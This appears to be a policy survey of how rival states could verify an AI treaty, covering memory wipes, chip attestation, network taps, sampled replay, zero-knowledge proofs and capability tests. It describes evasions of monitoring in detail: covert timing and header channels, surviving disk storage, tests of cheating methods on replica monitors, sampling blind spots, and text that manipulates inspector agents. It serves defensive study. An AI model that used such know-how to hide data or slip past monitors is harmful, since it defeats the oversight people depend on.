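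Including the disks raises the estimated wipe time to around 24 hours. Amodo scaled this figure up from filling a single one-terabyte drive, and it has not yet been tested on a whole rack. The drive was supposed to write 4,000 megabytes per second, but it slowed sharply after the first 12 gigabytes and took about an hour and 35 minutes to fill. A GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disk would take about 15 times as long if it wrote to its drives one after another. Amodo thinks writing to them in parallel might be faster.

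A wipe also has to be nearly complete. A rack with 100 recent Nvidia chips has about 19 terabytes of fast memory, and a one-gigabyte model would fit in 0.005% of that. Amodo expects a minimal operating system to leave less than a gigabyte unwiped. But one reading of its memory table is that over 100 terabytes per rack, mostly spare disk capacity that ordinary software can't reach, would survive the 24-hour wipe. That would be enough for 100 copies of a trillion-weight model. Wipes would be much faster and leave much less data behind if data centers kept their disks outside the racks, which Amodo lists as a question for further work. A rack without disks would lose about 3% of its working time to one 43-minute wipe a day.

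### Accounting for all the computing or memory

A prover can use proof of work or proof of memory to show that its declared inference takes up nearly all of its machines' computing power or memory. The verifier first replays a sample of recorded requests to confirm that the declared model produced the answers. It then measures how much computation or memory those requests needed, scales the result up to the whole workload, and compares the total with the machines' capacity. If the declared work accounts for 95% of capacity, at most 5% remains for anything else.

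Legitimate inference rarely uses a chip's full capacity for arithmetic. While generating text, a chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory and often uses less than half of that capacity. To account for 95% of it, a data center would have to fill the gap with pointless calculations, which use electricity and may slow down the real work.

Memory may be easier to account for. In Lucid's example pod, the weights take up 6 of the 13.5 terabytes and open conversations take up part of the rest. The prover could fill the remaining space with numbers the verifier has chosen, as in a wipe. But the space that conversations need changes from second to second, and the verifier would have to keep its estimate accurate to within a few percent.

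### Three thresholds for slowing training

Much of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, is itself inference, so limits on communication alone may slow it little. For this reason, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that the prototypes of the time would probably be ineffective. It proposes three thresholds and argues that meeting any one of them would probably slow training substantially with current methods.

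The first mechanism is a proof of work or memory that accounts for more than 95% of computation. The threshold is 95% because a state might be able to hide around 5% of its computing elsewhere, and a similar amount hidden at declared sites would add little.

The second limit is a memory wipe every few minutes. At 100 kilobytes per second, even a 3-gigabyte model takes 8 hours to transfer, so a wipe would erase it long before it finished loading. But Amodo estimates that one wipe takes 43 minutes, many times longer than the permitted interval, so this limit is still far from feasible.

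The third concerns covert channels, which are ways to send hidden information through permitted traffic. Replay can't rule them out, because the same model can give slightly different results when rerun and the verifier has to tolerate small mismatches. The analyst estimates that hidden information could make up about 1% of traffic in current prototypes, and he wants that share below 0.01%. With a cap of 100 kilobytes per second, this would cut hidden traffic from about 1,000 bytes per second to under 10. He notes that reinforcement learning begins to suffer when developers keep only a sixteenth of the data it generates, and the 0.01% limit would let them keep at most a ten-thousandth.

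When he wrote the post, after about a week's work on the question, he knew of no prototype that met any of the three. After more thought and conversations, he added that he considered it feasible to develop the measures at short notice and expected some prototypes within months. He named proof of memory and replay as probably workable, but not memory wipes, which fits Amodo's results.

He thinks any of the three would probably delay developers by at least a year while they looked for new training methods. But he sees no fundamental reason why training must need more communication than inference, so the delay could be much shorter if AI systems were by then inventing such methods quickly.

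### Whose model is running

None of these limits shows whose model a data center is serving. A stolen model takes in and sends out text at the same rate as a legitimate one, and fits in the same pod if it is no larger. Sarbakysh and Moskvin state that their method cannot distinguish inference on one model from inference on another.

Slow connections make theft harder. At 100 kilobytes per second, a one-terabyte weights file would take almost four months to leave a rack over the network. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), from the American research organization RAND, proposes purpose-built sites that would protect models from the most capable states by strictly separating systems and using connections that carry data in only one direction. RAND says these sites could be built today with proven technology, but they would not detect a copy of a model that had already left.

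Memory wipes come closest to checking which model is running, because the owner has to reload a model after each wipe. A verifier that controls the reloading can refuse any file that is not on a list of approved models. The protection then comes from the list and a reliable way to match files to it. Without them, a state could serve a stolen model from a data center that obeyed every limit on traffic and memory.

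## Chips that report what they run

A chip could check the weights it loads against a list of approved models. Every weight has to enter the chip's memory before the model can answer a request, so circuits or software inside the chip are well placed to record which file was loaded. Baker and colleagues think features built into chips could eventually leave smaller margins of error than any other verification layer. But the prover owns the chip that produces the evidence, and a company in one of the two rival countries probably designed it.

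### Measuring, signing and comparing

Remote attestation is a way for a computer to give a distant party evidence of what software it is running. In a data center that serves a model, it could work as follows:

1. At the factory, the maker puts a secret number, the private key, into each chip, where ordinary software cannot read it. The maker also issues a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
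2. When the machine starts, a small permanent program computes the hash of the next program before running it. That program does the same for the one after it, and so on up to the software that serves the model. The resulting set of hashes is the measurement.
3. The serving software loads the weights and adds their hash to the measurement.
4. The verifier sends a random number. The chip signs the number and the measurement together with its private key. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, and the random number shows that the report is new.
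5. The verifier compares each hash with the values that the treaty allows.

Commercial systems don't necessarily include the weights in the measurement. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a reference design in which the attested program is a general-purpose loader that can run many models. The weights reach the loader separately in encrypted form, so a signed report on the loader doesn't identify the model. A treaty would need a loader that always hashes the weights and includes the hash in the signed report. At two gigabytes per second, one processor core would take a little over eight minutes to hash a one-terabyte file, but many cores could share the work, and the machine would repeat it only when it reloaded the model.

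Changing a single weight produces a different hash, so the chip can confirm only that a model exactly matches one on the approved list. If the model doesn't match, the hash doesn't show whether the file is a stolen model, a distilled copy or a harmless experiment.

The verifier also must know what the approved software does, because a hash doesn't reveal flaws or hidden functions in a program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose letting all parties read the source code. To confirm that the program on the machine came from that code, each party can compile it independently and check that the results are identical. This requires a build process that gives everyone exactly the same file.

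### What current chips offer

Attestation usually comes as part of a trusted execution environment, or enclave, an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. The hardware also disables debugging tools that would let someone watch or alter a program inside. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell these cloud services, mainly to customers who want to keep their data private from the machines' owners. Nvidia's H100 extends the protection to AI work. It can take in encrypted weights and requests, decrypt them only in its own memory, and encrypt the answers before they leave.

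An enclave can also limit where a model runs. The owner encrypts the weights and keeps the decryption key on a separate server. The enclave sends that server a signed report, and the server releases the key only if the report matches an approved value. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline except when a model has to load. A treaty body could share control of the key server and log each time a model loads.

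Large models add a complication because a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 H100s, and data constantly passes between them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic do not analyze the security of the links between chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) reported that confidential computing on graphics chips did not yet support work spread across several of them, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Nvidia has since marketed its Blackwell chips as able to protect those links.

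A harder problem is that today's enclaves are not secure against physical attacks (Bellemare, 2024, *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*). Researchers have broken commercial enclaves through physical access. This may be an acceptable risk for a cloud customer, since an attacker would first have to get into the building, but a state that wants to run a stolen model in its own data center already has physical access.

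### Hardware built for a treaty

Petrie and colleagues designed their proposal for cases where the chip's owner may attack the hardware. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work. Their flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, puts the AI chip and all its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, much simpler chip called a guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt it, record it and sign statements about it.

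If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a circuit that erases the signing key and any other secrets. The circuit could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses inside it. Petrie and colleagues would keep this system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could set it off remotely.

Guarantee processors in different machines could combine their records into one statement, for example that a model's training stayed below an agreed number of operations, without revealing exactly how many it used. They could also enforce rules that a group of states had jointly signed. One such rule might allow only approved models to run, and the processor would block any other file. To keep the rules current, each processor could require a software update every three months and stop the AI chip if none arrived.

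The most useful rule for stolen models limits where weights can go. The processor could encrypt weights before they left the enclosure, so that only certain other flexHEG devices could decrypt them. If developers both trained and served a model on such hardware, a thief who copied the file could not run it elsewhere. Neither this rule nor a shared key server would help with weights that had already leaked or prevent distillation.

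The hardware also cannot detect the purpose of a request. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches for weaknesses in a computer system. The computation is the same whether the user plans to repair or exploit the weaknesses.

Chips that enforce rules give considerable power to whoever controls those rules, so Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring several major states to approve any change to them. Chips that only report would give governments no new means of coercion, but governments would have to deal with violations after they happened. Even with enforcement, a state that makes its own chips could gradually leave the agreement by producing chips without these controls.

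The guarantee processor could be a new part of every AI chip, but *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also considers retrofitted hardware, changes to the chip's built-in software, and a repurposed network card. The card already handles a server's outside traffic, so a custom version could serve a whole server or a small group of servers.

A monitor could also be placed in the memory. AI chips keep a model's weights in stacks of memory beside the processor, and a small chip, or chiplet, in each stack could record what the processor reads and writes. Constant rewriting of the weights would suggest training. The chiplet would have to know which part of the memory held the weights, because inference also writes data about each conversation there. The chiplet could come from a different company than the AI chip, but the two states would still have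 to trust that company.

### Whose keys and whose factory

Suppose the US has to convince China that an American data center full of Nvidia chips is running only approved models. The signed reports are only as reliable as Nvidia's protection of its keys. If the US government obtained the key that Nvidia uses to certify its chips, it could create valid reports from chips that didn't exist while the real ones ran something else. American inspectors would have the same doubt about Chinese chips in a Chinese data center.

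Using American chips in China would largely remove the Americans' doubt, but China would worry that circuits that report on a data center might also leak its secrets or let a foreign government shut it down.

Trusting the designer is not enough, because another company usually makes the chip. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that most chip designers rely on factories abroad, especially for the most advanced products. The risks it lists include counterfeits and trojans (hidden changes that make a chip misbehave). An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and manufacturers' tests mostly check that a chip does what its designers intended, not whether it also does something else. Researchers have demonstrated trojans that add no circuits and are nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

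*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Oxford, reviews defenses against such attacks from the first design to the finished chip. Ilhan and colleagues conclude that "no single technique provides sufficient protection" and recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest for the chips whose compromise would do the most damage. They also suggest neutral organizations to carry out the checks and ways for manufacturers to share evidence without revealing trade secrets. Nobody has asked a rival government whether it would accept even all these layers together, and the answer would depend partly on politics.

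### Ways to reduce the need for trust

Petrie and colleagues would make the whole flexHEG design public. Experts from each side would review the design decisions, and laboratories would take sample chips apart to check whether they matched the design. A guarantee processor is easier to examine than an AI chip because it does far less, and engineers could start from existing open designs for security chips, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. But Baker and colleagues still list checking a scanned chip against its design code, a basic part of this work, as an open research problem.

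Taking sample chips apart works best against a flaw that is in every chip, because any sample will contain it, although the laboratory still has to recognize it. Sampling is much weaker if a state tampers with only the 16 chips it needs to run one stolen model. A laboratory that examined 300 random chips from a stock of a million would have about a 0.5% chance of picking any of the 16. The verifier therefore also needs to know that nobody has altered or swapped chips between inspections.

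Petrie and colleagues expect early systems to rely on guarded sites with locks, tamper-evident seals, sensors and security cameras. These are cheap and available now, and inspectors from both countries can understand them. They can also protect chips whose own defenses are poor, if the verifier can trust the cameras and the people watching them.

Each side could also supply its own monitor, with the two sets of records required to agree. A false report would then get through only if both monitors failed in the same way. Some researchers would instead record a data center's traffic with outside equipment, so that the two sides wouldn't need chips they both trust.

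### Replacing the installed chips

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, but say strong physical security and sophisticated verification methods could take several years to develop. *Verification for International AI Governance* allows five years of serious effort for its own approach, which does not depend on perfecting every AI chip because it includes a data center that both sides have checked.

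New chips also take time to spread. By published estimates, the more ambitious features need 18 months to four years of research, then about four more years before enough chips have them. Even if every new chip had the features and the world's AI computing power doubled every year, older chips would still provide half of that power after one year and about 6% after four.

That 6%, like chips missing from a count, would matter more in a treaty that covered inference than in one limited to very large training runs. The old chips would be a smaller share of the total only because the total had grown. If none broke down, ten million H100s could still hold more than 600,000 copies of a trillion-weight model after four years. States would have to retire the old chips, retrofit them or keep them at guarded sites.

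### Chip security in American law

The United States is close to requiring some security features on exported AI chips, though the aim is to stop smuggling. The original House bill, the *Chip Security Act* (2025), required reports of chips that had gone to the wrong place or user, or that someone had tampered with. It also required an assessment of what further security mechanisms chips should have.

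The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version of the bill in March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The vote was 42 to 0, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, which reported that this version did not require companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown and accepted some of their existing security practices. In June, the bill's sponsor, Representative Huizenga, proposed adding chip security to the annual defense bill, starting with a government assessment of possible mechanisms (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

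By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the final defense bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Nvidia and other companies had earlier argued that tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. The same week, Nvidia said it would require specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips' locations for US government audits.

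Location tracking would help with the chip counts that any treaty needs, but it doesn't show which model a chip is running. The reports would also go to American authorities, so China would have little reason to rely on them. And because the requirement applies to exports, it wouldn't cover chips in American data centers, which China would most want to check.

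## Recording a data center's traffic and replaying samples

A verifier that trusts neither the chips in a data center nor the company that made them can still monitor the cables. A network tap is a device on a cable that copies or fingerprints the traffic passing through, whatever chips are at either end. In Cankaya's working draft, the prover would keep full records of the traffic, and the verifier would replay a small random sample, running the recorded computations again to check them.

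### Why record every workload

Cankaya starts from the rules a treaty might contain. Developers might have to report every model they train, get approval before using a model, obey bans on certain uses, and ensure that humans can read the reasoning their models write out before answering. In his view, the hardest breach to detect is the use of an approved model for a banned purpose, because the weights, the chips and the amount of computing would all comply and only the requests and answers would reveal it. A system that could catch this could also catch an unapproved model or a hidden training run, so he would record enough to identify each pass of data through a model.

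He asks readers whether this tries to do too much. It would be more than two states need if they wanted only Daley's advance warning of large training runs. But a treaty with an approved-model list needs evidence about individual workloads, because a verifier can't use totals to distinguish a stolen model from an approved one.

Cankaya also wants to collect this evidence without relying on a chip that both sides must trust. Nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build such electronics and, by his account, succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. He would let each side bring its own devices and have them check one another. Both sides would have to trust only simple parts such as an optical splitter, which is little more than two glass fibers fused so that light from one continues into both. It has no circuits to tamper with, and inspectors from both countries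 can examine it under a microscope.

### One request from arrival to verdict

Suppose a doctor asks a model to summarize a patient's notes. The request reaches the data center in packets, the small pieces that networks split data into. A gateway removes the encryption that protected the request on the internet, and the packets pass a tap on their way to a pod of a few hundred chips. The answer returns past the same tap, often one token at a time, with each token wrapped in about 200 bytes of formatting.

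The tap hashes the contents of the packets in groups and sends out only the hashes. It can't identify any of this as a medical question. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 150 packets to a group and one token in each packet. If the doctor's answer has 120 tokens and the next user's has 70, the first hash covers the doctor's whole answer and the first 30 tokens of the next. The second hash starts with the remaining 40. Large groups also protect the contents from guessing. If a hash covered just one token, a verifier could find it by hashing all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary and looking for the match.

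A splitter sends the hashes to both sides, and each side notes when they arrive. The prover hashes its own copy of the traffic and compares the results, which confirms that the tap sent the correct hashes and no other data. The prover keeps the full records and an index of which hashes belong to which request, while the verifier has only a growing list of hashes it cannot read.

Weeks later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, including the one that covers the doctor's answer. It sends its choice over a one-way link into a sealed room inside the prover's data center, and the prover must supply the matching records. The room contains at least three small computer clusters, including one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier, and one by a third party. Each cluster hashes the records to confirm they are the originals, rebuilds the doctor's request, and runs the declared model on it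 again. If the answer matches, the cluster checks that the model is on the approved list and looks for signs of a banned use.

The verdict leaves the room only if the clusters agree, and it normally contains little more than the hashes the verifier asked about. CIVET, a system for analyzing radiation readings from nuclear warheads, is a precedent from arms control. It gives inspectors a pass or fail result and keeps the readings secret.

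Replaying a large model requires fast AI chips, which are too complex for either side to rule out tampering. Cankaya proposes controlling them with a small, simple computer. The computer would give the AI chip the doctor's question but not the recorded answer, then compare the chip's answer with the recorded one. A tampered chip couldn't fake a match because it wouldn't know the recorded answer.

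### The Secure Gateway Device

Hashing commits the prover to the contents of the packets, but the prover could still hide information in their timing or in their headers, which carry addresses and other technical details. Cankaya and colleagues presented the Secure Gateway Device, designed to remove these covert channels, at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML. It sits where traffic enters and leaves the data center.

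Some header fields must be unpredictable, because an outsider who could predict them might hijack a connection. But if either side chose the values, it could use them to send messages. The device therefore overwrites these fields with random numbers that the two sides generate together. Each side's equipment picks a number and commits to it with a hash, and then both reveal their numbers. The device compares the two numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. If the prover picks 0110 and the verifier picks 1010, the result is 1100. Neither side can steer the result because each commits before seeing the other's number, and the result is random as long as at least one side picks randomly. The two sides prepare these numbers in advance to avoid delaying packets, and both can use splitters to check that the device used the right ones.

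The device controls timing by holding packets for perhaps ten milliseconds and releasing them on a fixed schedule. The hashes go through a similar step on their way to the verifier. The prover controls this step so that the verifier's equipment can't leak secrets through the timing of the hashes. Another splitter lets the verifier confirm that the prover did not alter the hashes.

Cankaya and colleagues say that their design still needs empirical validation. Their software simulation handled 39 megabits per second, while a typical data center link carries 100 gigabits per second. The individual parts have better precedents. Other researchers have cleaned packet headers at 100 gigabits per second, and the German stock exchange has used 60 commercial devices to tap and record the traffic on its trading network. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration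 in a few months.

The device can check only the traffic that passes through it, so guards and sensors would have to rule out every other connection, including radio and signals sent through power lines. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to hold such leaks to around a kilobit per second than to eliminate them. That limit would protect weights well, since a one-terabyte file would take about 250 years to leave the building. But it would do little against a hidden workload with short answers, because it still allows about 30 tokens of text per second, which is faster than people read.

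Cankaya and colleagues would cover this gap by also accounting for the chips' computing capacity. Scher and Thiergart would do this accounting with a registry of what the chips did. This can work for large training runs but is unlikely to work for a single copy of a stolen model, because the copy can run on 16 chips, which is only 0.008% of the chips in a 200,000-chip data center.

### How many samples are enough

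Suppose a share p of the prover's records is false, and the verifier checks k records at random. Each checked record is true with probability 1 − p, so all k are true with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and the verifier finds at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If 0.1% of the records are false and the verifier checks 3,200, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 96%.

| Share of records that are false | 300 samples | 3,200 samples | 100,000 samples |
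|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001% | 0.3% | 3% | 63% |

The formula doesn't include the total number of records, so 3,200 checks give the same assurance for a small data center as for a huge one, as long as the total is much larger than the sample. But the assurance applies only to the share of false records, and their number could still be large. Cankaya's reference case is a group of 200,000 chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day, and 0.1% of that is 17 million requests.

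A team of military hackers might need only 10,000 requests a day. If the verifier checked 3,200 requests a day, it would have about a 0.2% chance of picking one of the team's requests on any given day, and about an even chance over a year. Sampling would reliably expose large-scale use of a stolen model but might miss a small team for months.

The formula also assumes that replay exposes every false record in the sample. Baker and colleagues split this assumption into two requirements. Faithfulness means that the declared workload produces the recorded result, and uniqueness means that there is no practical way to produce the record without running that workload. Without uniqueness, a prover could prepare a false record that passes the replay.

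### Deterring a state that has to stay hidden

A state that wants to break a treaty while staying in it has to avoid detection every time, whereas an attacker who doesn't care about secrecy can keep trying until it succeeds once. Cankaya takes this distinction from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who call a cheater that needs to stay hidden a covert adversary. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the expected gain. For the hacking team above, with an even chance of detection over a year, the penalty would have to be more than twice the gain.

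The longer a cheating scheme runs, the more likely the verifier is to discover it. A scheme with a 1% risk of discovery each day has a 97% chance of being discovered within a year. The verifier can also combine several imperfect checks, because the cheater has to get past all of them on every attempt.

The argument has limits, some of which Cankaya acknowledges. A state can build a replica of the monitoring system, secretly test its cheating methods there, and use only those that work. Penalties also have to come soon enough to deter cheating. A government might accept near-certain discovery later if it believed that a few months of cheating would give it a lasting advantage. Daley's proposal for reciprocal warning has the same weakness.

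### Replay on hardware the verifier trusts

In Cankaya's sealed room, the verifier replays the work on its own cluster. That cluster has the program and the weights, so it can compare both with approved versions, and it needs only a fraction of the data center's computing power. If it had 1% of that power, and replay took ten times as much computing as the original work, it could check one task in every 1,000. A prover that ran 1,000 false tasks should expect to get caught about once.

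The replay also has to reproduce the output exactly, because tolerating mismatches leaves a covert channel open. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) argues that this is possible if the prover records a few settings along with each output. The main drawback of this kind of replay is that equipment trusted by the verifier but not by the prover has to process the prover's weights and its customers' text.

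### Replay on the prover's own hardware

The prover could keep its secrets by running the replay on its own machines. The verifier would see only hashes of the inputs and outputs, and would compare them with the hashes from the taps. But because the verifier couldn't read the program, a prover could record a training program, replay it accurately, and pass the check.

Reuter and colleagues propose a way to rule this out in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026). A workload is compartmentalized if the prover can divide it into separate tasks that each stay within fixed limits on input, output and computation. Inference fits this description because each answer depends only on a fixed model and the text of one conversation. Large training runs do not fit, because each step depends on the results of all earlier steps.

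One of the paper's authors has illustrated the difference with an example. A million tokens of text take up about two megabytes. Reproducing one training step of Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, would require its current weights and a record of past corrections, which together take up 10 to 20 terabytes, or 5 to 10 million times as much. A cheater could shrink this amount, but would have to do so by a very large factor.

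The paper argues that a data center could not pass its checks while doing a frontier training run, even with training methods designed to evade them. One outside reader found the idea promising but had not yet worked out whether it works. The limits might also catch some distillation, since training a 100-billion-weight model involves roughly a terabyte of data at each step, at 8 to 16 bytes per weight. However, the paper's claim covers only frontier training.

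Like the limits on traffic and memory, compartmentalization does not show which model is running, since a stolen model also answers each request from fixed weights. To enforce an approved-model list, the verifier would also need the hash of the weights and a reason to believe that the prover's machine had loaded those weights.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement could be that a model whose weights have a certain hash produced a certain answer to a certain request. If the hash is on the approved-model list, the verifier knows that an approved model gave the answer, and the prover doesn't have to let the verifier's equipment process the weights or the request. Cankaya's second plan is to replace the sealed room with such proofs if they become practical.

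The obstacle is the amount of computing these proofs take. A system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. By the rule of thumb used earlier, the same kind of chip can run the pass itself in less than half a second. zkLLM also proves a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, and that version's results differ slightly from those of a real chip. An independent analyst tried proving a chip's exact arithmetic, including rounding, and found it took more than a million times as long as the original computation. That test used tiny models and hid their weights but not their structure.

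The analyst argues that even a million-fold overhead may be practical, because the prover needs to prove only the tokens that the verifier picks. If a data center sets aside 0.1% of its computing for proofs, it can prove 10⁻³ ÷ 10⁶ = 10⁻⁹ of its output, or one token in a billion. Google reported in May 2025 that it was processing 480 trillion tokens a month. At that volume, one in a billion comes to 16,000 proofs a day, five times the 3,200 in the example above. A prover could produce about a billion false tokens before it should expect to be caught. At a few bytes each, those tokens could carry a few gigabytes of hidden data.

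In the comments under this estimate, a contributor to the verification plan in *AI 2040* at first accepted the reasoning, having previously assumed that the prover would need to prove every token. After talking to specialists, the contributor objected that a proof of one token must also cover all the earlier tokens in the conversation. With an average of 10,000 earlier tokens, the overhead would grow from a million to ten billion. The Google-sized service could then produce only 48 proofs a month, which would have less than a 5% chance of exposing misreporting of 0.1%.

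The analyst replied that the prover could avoid this by committing to the model's working memory after every token, so that it would have to prove only the step the verifier picked. But this change exposed an error in the original estimate. Each step would now output about 30 kilobytes of working memory as well as a token, so a billion false steps could carry tens of terabytes of hidden data rather than a few gigabytes. The analyst still considers that tolerable. It seems less tolerable for a treaty concerned with stolen models, because 30 terabytes is enough for 30 copies of a trillion-weight model, though a cap on traffic would limit how fast they could be sent out. The exchange did not settle the matter, and the contributor said that solutions to the original problem were on the way.

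Cankaya's own calculation uses zkLLM's speed and assumes each request is proved in one pass, so the time per proof already includes the earlier tokens. At 803 seconds per proof for a model with 13 billion weights, 100 chips could complete almost 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.03% of that day's requests were false. He extrapolates that each proof would take ten times as much chip time for a model 100 times larger.

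Some researchers think that better designs could remove most of the overhead. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes a system for training runs in which the prover commits to intermediate results as the run proceeds, taps record the traffic between machines, and each proof covers only a sampled part of the work. Peigné and colleagues estimate an overhead of only 2 to 10% on the training run itself, whereas Baker and colleagues had estimated an overhead of about 500,000 times. They also estimate that a proof of concept would take about three years. The lower overhead figure comes partly from small tests and partly from projections, and the design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their weights for each token.

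Any such system would also depend on the correctness of the program that checks the proofs. If its designers left out a necessary condition, the program could accept a proof of a false statement without anyone noticing. Existing proof systems have had errors of this kind.

### Whether the recorded program was inference

A successful replay shows that the recorded program turns the recorded input into the recorded output. A training program can also pass this test, so passing it does not show that the program was running inference.

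Even if the verifier's machine can read the program, someone still has to determine what it does. Rice's theorem implies that no method can correctly classify every program by its behavior. Developers could write their software in a restricted form that is easier to analyze, or the two sides could accept some false alarms. The plan in *AI 2040* would use a list of approved serving programs as well as approved models, so that the verifier only has to compare hashes. This would suit a stable service, but a company that changed its software weekly would need a new approval each time.

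Verifiers could classify every workload correctly and still not know how its outputs will be used. A declared data center could run only inference on an approved model, with every replay matching, and someone could later use the answers to train another model elsewhere.

Cankaya would have inspector agents, which are language models, read a sampled record inside the sealed room and return a short verdict. One published design, *Agentic Witnessing*, allows only four answers: true, false, unsure or error. Inspector agents can make mistakes, and text in a record might manipulate them. However, if the prover had to keep old records, the verifier could re-examine them with better software, so a cheater would have to fool future inspectors as well.

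### Telling faults from cheating

A replay can fail because a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory, the replay software has a bug, or the prover lied. The mismatch looks the same in each case. Deterrence weakens if the prover can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, but false alarms will soon destroy the treaty if the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons as an example of the danger of acting on ambiguous evidence.

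Suppose one honest replay in 100,000 fails. A verifier that checked 3,200 records a day would see about 12 failures a year. A prover that falsified 0.1% of its records would add about three a day, which would stand out within a week. A prover that falsified 0.001% would add only about 12 a year and could blame them on ordinary faults.

The two sides would therefore have to measure the normal failure rate before they relied on the system. As a rough starting point, Cankaya and colleagues estimate from Meta's published figures on training its Llama 3 model that a cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. A prover that reported several times as many would have to explain why.

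In Cankaya's draft, a prover that can't produce a record matching its hash fails the check outright. A replay that gives the wrong output leads to an investigation. So does a disagreement between the clusters, and in that case no verdict leaves the room. The verifier's cluster could disagree on purpose to send out one bit of information, so the two sides would also agree on how many disagreements to tolerate.

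He wants them to agree in advance on a series of increasingly revealing investigative steps that ends in a finding of either error or malice. The draft does not say what those steps would be, partly because the choice is political. The steps will be hard to negotiate because each would give the verifier more of the information that the sealed room is meant to protect.

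## Testing what deployed models can do instead of where they came from

An inspector could measure what a data center's model can do without establishing whose model it is. The treaty would limit ability in some dangerous field, such as breaking into computer networks, and the limit would apply to any model, whether a state had trained it, stolen it or distilled it from another. Such testing falls under subgoal 1B. Baker and colleagues point out that a prover can describe its model honestly and still break the rules, so someone has to test the model even after other checks have confirmed which one ran.

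### The case for ignoring origin

The harm a model can do depends on its abilities, and training compute is only a rough guide to them. A capability test covers stolen and distilled models, which can escape a training threshold. It also covers models that gain ability by reasoning for longer, provided inspectors give them as much time to reason as their owners would. Ord expects this kind of gain to undermine training thresholds.

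Testing what models can do would also spare inspectors from having to decide who copied whose model, a dispute that diplomats may be unable to settle. When the United States and China announced their AI dialogue, neither mentioned distillation, although it is among the most contentious AI issues between them, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (2026).

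Testing has supporters in both the United States and China. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants qualified third parties to test models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He would let a government agency block or withdraw a model that failed, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, by Dong of Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls for testing models before release to see whether they can write attack code, spread dangerous knowledge or deceive people.

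These proposals are for testing in general, and the people who made them do not necessarily want to ignore where models came from. Amodei also wants to restrict distillation and prevent weight theft, an analyst told The Indian Express.

A treaty would need a definition of dangerous ability that inspectors can measure. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how governments can turn broad goals into claims that others can check. They describe three complementary ways to check these claims: oversight, proofs and technical infrastructure. They say practical arrangements still need research and testing.

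Scher and Thiergart chose training thresholds because of this difficulty. They think an ideal agreement might restrict dangerous development and deployment directly, perhaps through international approval of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They judged the field's understanding of AI safety too undeveloped for that, so they used training computation as a proxy. MIRI's later draft agreement, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), also restricts the scale of training. Rival states can agree more easily on a count of operations than on what makes a model dangerous.

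### How an inspection would run

Suppose a treaty bars states from deploying any model that can complete more than half of a defined class of network intrusion tasks. A technical annex would have to specify the tools the model may use, the number of attempts per task, the token limit per attempt and the scoring method.

To let inspectors test a model, its owner would copy the weights into a trusted cluster, a set of computers that the verifier supplies and operates while the prover controls everything that leaves the room. Baker and colleagues note that testing only the public version would miss private uses, such as disinformation operations and cyberattacks. A dishonest owner might also recognize inspectors who logged in to the public version and give them different answers. Enclaves inside AI chips could replace the cluster if both sides trusted the chips. Britain's AI Security Institute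 has used enclaves in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. With either method, inspectors need separate evidence that the weights they test are the ones in service.

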